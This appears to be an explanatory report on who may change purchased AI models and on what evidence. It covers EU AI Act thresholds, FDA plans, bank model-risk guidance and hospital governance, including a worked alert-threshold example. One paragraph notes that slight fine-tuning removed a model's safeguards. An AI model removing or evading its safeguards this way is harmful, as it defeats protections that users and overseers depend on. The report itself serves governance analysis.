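Suppose a developer trained a model with 14 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, and a bank then fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens:

original training = 6 × 14 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴

one third of that ≈ 5 × 10²³

fine-tuning = 6 × 14 billion × 100 million ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁸

The bank's fine-tuning would have to be about 60,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The bank could still become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the model for credit scoring, because that status depends on the model's purpose.

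A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but a company could avoid it by stopping at 30% of the original computation or by presenting one large modification as several smaller ones. The amount of computation is also a poor guide to harm. In the experiments described earlier, a little fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards, yet that change would count as minor under the threshold.

If the law gives only general criteria for substantial modification, two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same retraining. To make decisions more predictable, CERRE favours adding performance thresholds where feasible, but warns that these should not favour particular technologies.

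### Postponed dates and missing guidelines

The 2026 regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors can keep selling new copies of the same model without losing the exemption. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Retraining could therefore bring an older system under the rules for the first time, which gives vendors a reason not to retrain a drifting model.

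The exemption for planned changes may not apply to older systems, because they have had no conformity assessment under the Act in which changes could be planned. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

Hospitals also cannot yet know how much of Article 25 will apply to their medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit many of the Act's duties, including those in Article 25.

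According to the European Commission's *Article 96* page, the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the article sets no deadline. The Commission included them in its list for 2026, which is reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. However, Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists drafts only on classifying high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents.

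CERRE recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not qualify. EU guidance on medical devices already does this for software, with a flowchart to help companies decide. Another possible template is the draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law, where the test is whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

### What remains uncertain for deployers

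| Question | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the vendor's plan? | The FDA | The vendor itself for hiring and credit; often an independent assessor for medical devices |
| When does an unplanned change need review? | When it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly changes the intended use | When it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose |
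| What if the deployer retrains the model? | It may count as a remanufacturer, but the position of hospitals is unclear | It becomes the provider if the modification is substantial, but the threshold is unclear |
| Must the vendor help? | This depends largely on the contract | Yes, with documentation and some technical access |

A US hospital can find out fairly easily whether its vendor may make a particular change, because the FDA has approved a specific list of changes. The hospital has much less guidance on what changes it may make itself. A European deployer will have an explicit rule about its own changes, but cannot yet tell which ones go beyond routine maintenance.

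An FDA plan has no legal force in the EU, but a vendor that sells the same product to hospitals in the US and the EU can reuse the plan's list of changes, test methods and performance limits in its European documentation. A hospital can ask for both documents and check whether they cover the changes it is most likely to need, such as recalibration, new thresholds and local retraining.

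## Who should decide on a change, and on what evidence?

The law leaves many decisions about a purchased model to its vendor and its deployer, and they may disagree. Some people think the vendor should maintain a single model and update it for every customer. Others would let each deployer tune its own copy, or would require an independent party to approve a change before it affects patients or loan applicants.

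### One model for all customers, or one for each?

A vendor has the training data, the specialists and reports from all its customers. Suppose that 95 organisations use a model (the number that used the second version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025) and each runs it on 5,000 cases a year. A fault that affects 1 case in 10,000 would occur about once every two years at each organisation, where staff would probably take it for an ordinary error. It would occur about 48 times a year across all 95, so the vendor could notice a pattern and correct the fault for everyone with one update.

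If each organisation has its own version, the vendor may be unable to reproduce a fault that one of them reports, and it has to test any correction 95 times, once for each version. In the earlier example, detecting a gain of 1.5 points took about 1,900 labelled cases, so testing every version would take about 180,000. Some bad versions could also pass by chance. If 20 of the 95 were unacceptable and each had a 5% chance of passing its test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

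The case for local tuning is that the deployer has the recent outcomes, knows about the new scanner or admissions policy, and treats the patients whom a bad score would harm. An update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at one clinic. Sharing one model also repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. If every bank in a region uses the same credit model, an applicant wrongly rejected at one bank will be rejected at the others too.

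But tuning takes staff and cases that many deployers lack. In a survey of 2,203 US hospitals, members of hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive models they had developed themselves (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The researchers think most of these "self-developed" models are modified commercial ones.

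A sensible default is for the vendor to control the weights and the deployer to control the threshold and any recalibration, which need far fewer cases than retraining. Thresholds have to be set locally, as the hospitals that trained Epic's sepsis model on their own patients found. Local training is worth adding where a deployer can show that the locally trained model performs better than the general one.

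### Should someone independent approve the change?

Neither the vendor nor the department that chose the model is a neutral judge. The vendor wants to sell its product and support as few versions as possible, and the department may not want to admit that the model has failed. Epic, for example, reported much better results for its first sepsis model than outside researchers found.

Outside approval also has drawbacks. Until the reviewer finishes, a drifting model stays in use or patients go without it. If each review took two weeks, 95 local versions of one product would keep one reviewer busy for more than three and a half years. The reviewer also seldom has its own data and relies on cases that the vendor or deployer supplies. The FDA's change control plans avoid part of the review delay.

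A reviewer from inside the organisation can be independent. US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for a critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A hospital employee who neither chose nor tuned the model could meet that standard, while a consultant paid by the vendor might not.

### What bank supervisors recommend

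That definition comes from the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued on 17 April 2026. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, which had set out US supervisors' approach to banks' models since 2011.

A bank may never see the code, data or method behind a purchased model, but the supervisors think the same principles apply. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance. Its own staff or an outside party should validate the model, and the bank should keep comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. An analyst who recalibrates a vendor's credit score would have to explain why and let someone else check the result.

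Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The supervisors accept that this may not be possible when a model is needed urgently, and suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until it has been validated. The same approach suits an emergency repair.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also restates in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

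The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) out of the guidance. It therefore covers a bank's credit and fraud models but not the language model that sorts its complaints, and the bank has to set its own controls for that model. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on these kinds of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

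### What hospitals do

US hospitals also have voluntary guidance, the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the coalition develops good practice with health systems and technology companies. They recommend that a hospital:

- make a formal group responsible for AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and keep the hospital's board informed;
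- ask vendors before buying whether they will tune or validate the model on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients;
- settle in the contract who will monitor the model;
- set up a channel through which the vendor reports model changes, so that staff can make an extra check;
- treat a serious loss of performance after an update like any other patient safety event.

The guidance leaves open who should approve a vendor's update and how much evidence they need.

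Many hospitals have not tested the models they use. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought theirs.

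ASTP's survey the following year suggests that the gap is widening. The table shows what share of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models.

| | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 38% |

These figures may overstate testing at hospitals that belong to a health system. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because a larger one in the same system had run a test.

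Nong and colleagues suggest that some hospitals don't test because of cost, a lack of technical skills or financial incentives, or a belief that testing is not required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Some hospitals may also underestimate the harm of not testing. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a model at Penn Medicine that prompted doctors to have an important conversation with cancer patients who were likely to die. During the pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. The oncologist who led a study of the model said it failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors.

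In ASTP's 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can catch more problems, but each may assume that another will act. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Even with this arrangement, one of the three needs the authority to stop the model.

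### What hospitals want from vendors

Hospital information officers increasingly ask what vendors owe them after a model goes live. *‘AI is a living organism’* (Dyrda, 2026) addresses this question and features the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. The question also came up repeatedly at a July meeting covered in *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health predicted there that nearly every product a hospital buys will soon contain a model that changes on the vendor's schedule. She argued that no health system can monitor all these models, so hospitals will have to choose vendors partly by which ones monitor the models for them.

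Money is part of the problem. McCaney said that UCLA Health's IT workforce had grown from under 300 before 2013 to more than 1,000, with no matching rise in what the hospital is paid for care. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer has also found clinical AI far more expensive to maintain than expected.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), whose contributors include hospitals and device makers, suggests contract terms to address such concerns. Vendors would give 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, with a test environment where the hospital can try each update first. The hospital could delay or reject an update, and the vendor would help it return to the old version if the new one did worse. Vendors would also give at least 12 to 18 months' notice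 of a product's end of life, compared with the 60 days that some vendors of language models give.

Some of these terms conflict. The guide also advises hospitals not to let vendors train models on their data without written consent. That protects patients' privacy, but a vendor without recent outcomes cannot retrain its model for the patients it now serves. If hundreds of customers can reject updates, the vendor has to support many old versions. A hospital could agree to share outcomes for a stated purpose and to postpone updates only for a fixed period.

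### From alarm to sign-off

The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, a log of decisions, and a plan for first pausing a model, then recalibrating it, and finally retiring it.

A hospital uses a vendor's model to warn when patients on its wards are deteriorating. The hospital opens a cancer unit, and within three months the nurses there complain of constant alerts. According to the records, the model flags 40% of the unit's patients, compared with 10% elsewhere.

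The model's steward, a senior doctor, can turn it off at once without asking a committee. An on-call manager has the same power at night. Since the model also finds patients who need help, the doctor turns off alerts only in the cancer unit and has nurses there check vital signs more often. Only the hospital's AI committee can turn the alerts back on.

A data scientist checks the data feeds and finds no fault. The unit's patients are simply sicker than those on other wards. The vendor's instructions allow thresholds from 8% to 20%, so the data scientist proposes raising the unit's threshold from 10% to 16%.

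Before anyone sees results, the committee sets two conditions. The new threshold must flag at least 75% of the patients who deteriorate, and at least a quarter of the patients it flags must be ones who deteriorate. An analyst from the quality department, who had no part in the proposal, then applies the current and new thresholds to the stored scores of 500 patients. Doctors who have not seen the scores decide from the records which patients deteriorated.

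| Threshold | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients caught | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 34 of 40 | 17% |
| 16% | 110 | 31 of 40 | 28% |

The new threshold meets both conditions. It removes 87 false alarms but misses three more patients, and deciding whether that is acceptable takes clinical judgement, which a statistical test cannot replace. The evidence is also thin. With only 40 deteriorating patients, the true share caught could be from about 62% to 88%. The committee, which includes a doctor and a nurse from the unit, therefore approves the change for three months, without a vote from the data scientist. The change then lapses unless new results support it.

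Before the alerts resume, the steward tells the unit's staff what kind of patient the new threshold is likely to miss. The steward also informs the vendor and the team whose bed-planning software uses the alerts. If the new threshold had failed the test, the alerts would have stayed off in the unit while the hospital asked the vendor to retrain the model.

The record of the change should let a stranger reconstruct the decision.

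| Entry | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Change | Cancer unit's threshold raised from 10% to 16%; model version and other settings unchanged |
| Reason | Nurses' complaints, the 40% alert rate, and the checks that ruled out a faulty feed |
| Alternatives | Keeping the old threshold; leaving the model off in the unit |
| Test | Which 500 patients, who judged the outcomes, and the conditions set beforehand |
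| Result | 87 fewer false alarms and three more missed patients, with their case numbers |
| People | Who suspended, proposed, tested and approved, and any objections |
| Notice | Who received word of the change, and when |
| Way back | The old settings, and the number of missed cases that would restore them |
| Dates | When the alerts stopped and resumed, and when the approval lapses |

The dates also help with later retraining, because they show which patients' outcomes the alerts could not have influenced.

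### Dividing the decisions

In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*, the association wants each party's responsibility to match its authority and ability to prevent harm. The same principle can guide who decides on each kind of change.

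| Change | Who proposes it | Who tests it | Who approves it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold within the vendor's range | Deployer's steward or data scientist | A colleague who did not propose it | Deployer's committee | Missed cases and false alarms among recent local cases |
| Local fine-tune | Deployer, with the vendor's written agreement | Someone who did not train it | Deployer's committee, plus an outside reviewer if errors could cause serious harm | Paired test on later cases, subgroup results, shadow running |
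| Vendor retrain | Vendor | Vendor, then the deployer on its own cases | Vendor for release; deployer for use at its own sites | Vendor's test report and a local paired test |
| Withdrawal | Anyone who uses the model | Nobody before a suspension; the committee reviews it afterwards | Steward for immediate suspension; committee for permanent withdrawal | A credible sign of harm to suspend; errors beyond tolerance and no timely repair to withdraw |

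Some changes will also need a regulator's approval. The vendor should be able to suspend the model too, since it may learn of a dangerous fault from another customer first.

Suspending a model needs less evidence than the other changes because it is easy to reverse. But if the model's alerts save lives, every day without them does harm, so the committee should review a suspension within days.

If the vendor installs updates automatically, the deployer's approval of a retrained model has little effect. The deployer then cannot prevent any harm from the update, so under the association's principle the vendor should bear more of the responsibility.

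### When a deployer cannot test

Some deployers have too few cases to test a model, however skilled their staff. Suppose a rural hospital treats ten patients with sepsis a year and its model flags six of them. The true share of sepsis patients the model would flag could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model is good or poor. If 30 similar hospitals pooled their cases, they would have 300 and could measure the share to within about 5.5 percentage points. A pooled result can hide a broken data feed at one hospital, so each hospital should still monitor its own missing values and alert rate, which it can do without knowing patients' outcomes.

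A university, a hospital association or a larger health system could run such a pool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement mentions academic partners and outside consultants as sources of expertise, and bank supervisors accept validation by outside parties as long as the bank oversees it. The vendor may be the cheapest evaluator, but it would be judging its own product. If the vendor does the evaluation, someone else should choose the test cases and see all the results.

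Small hospitals can also wait until others have tried an update. This works only if the early users have similar patients and are allowed to share what they find. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's list of contract terms includes confidentiality of test results and performance metrics, which could prevent that sharing. Hospitals should ask for an exception that lets them share results with the vendor's other customers. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI also encourage confidential reports of AI-related safety events to independent organisations, which can warn other hospitals about a bad update.

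24x7 reports that the Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. This certification does not replace testing a model, because the guidance behind it covers how hospitals manage AI and is not meant to establish whether a particular model works.

A hospital without access to shared testing should limit purchased models to tasks where staff can easily notice and correct an error, such as scheduling. If a model influences urgent treatment, the hospital may be safer keeping its previous procedure until someone has tested the model on patients like its own.
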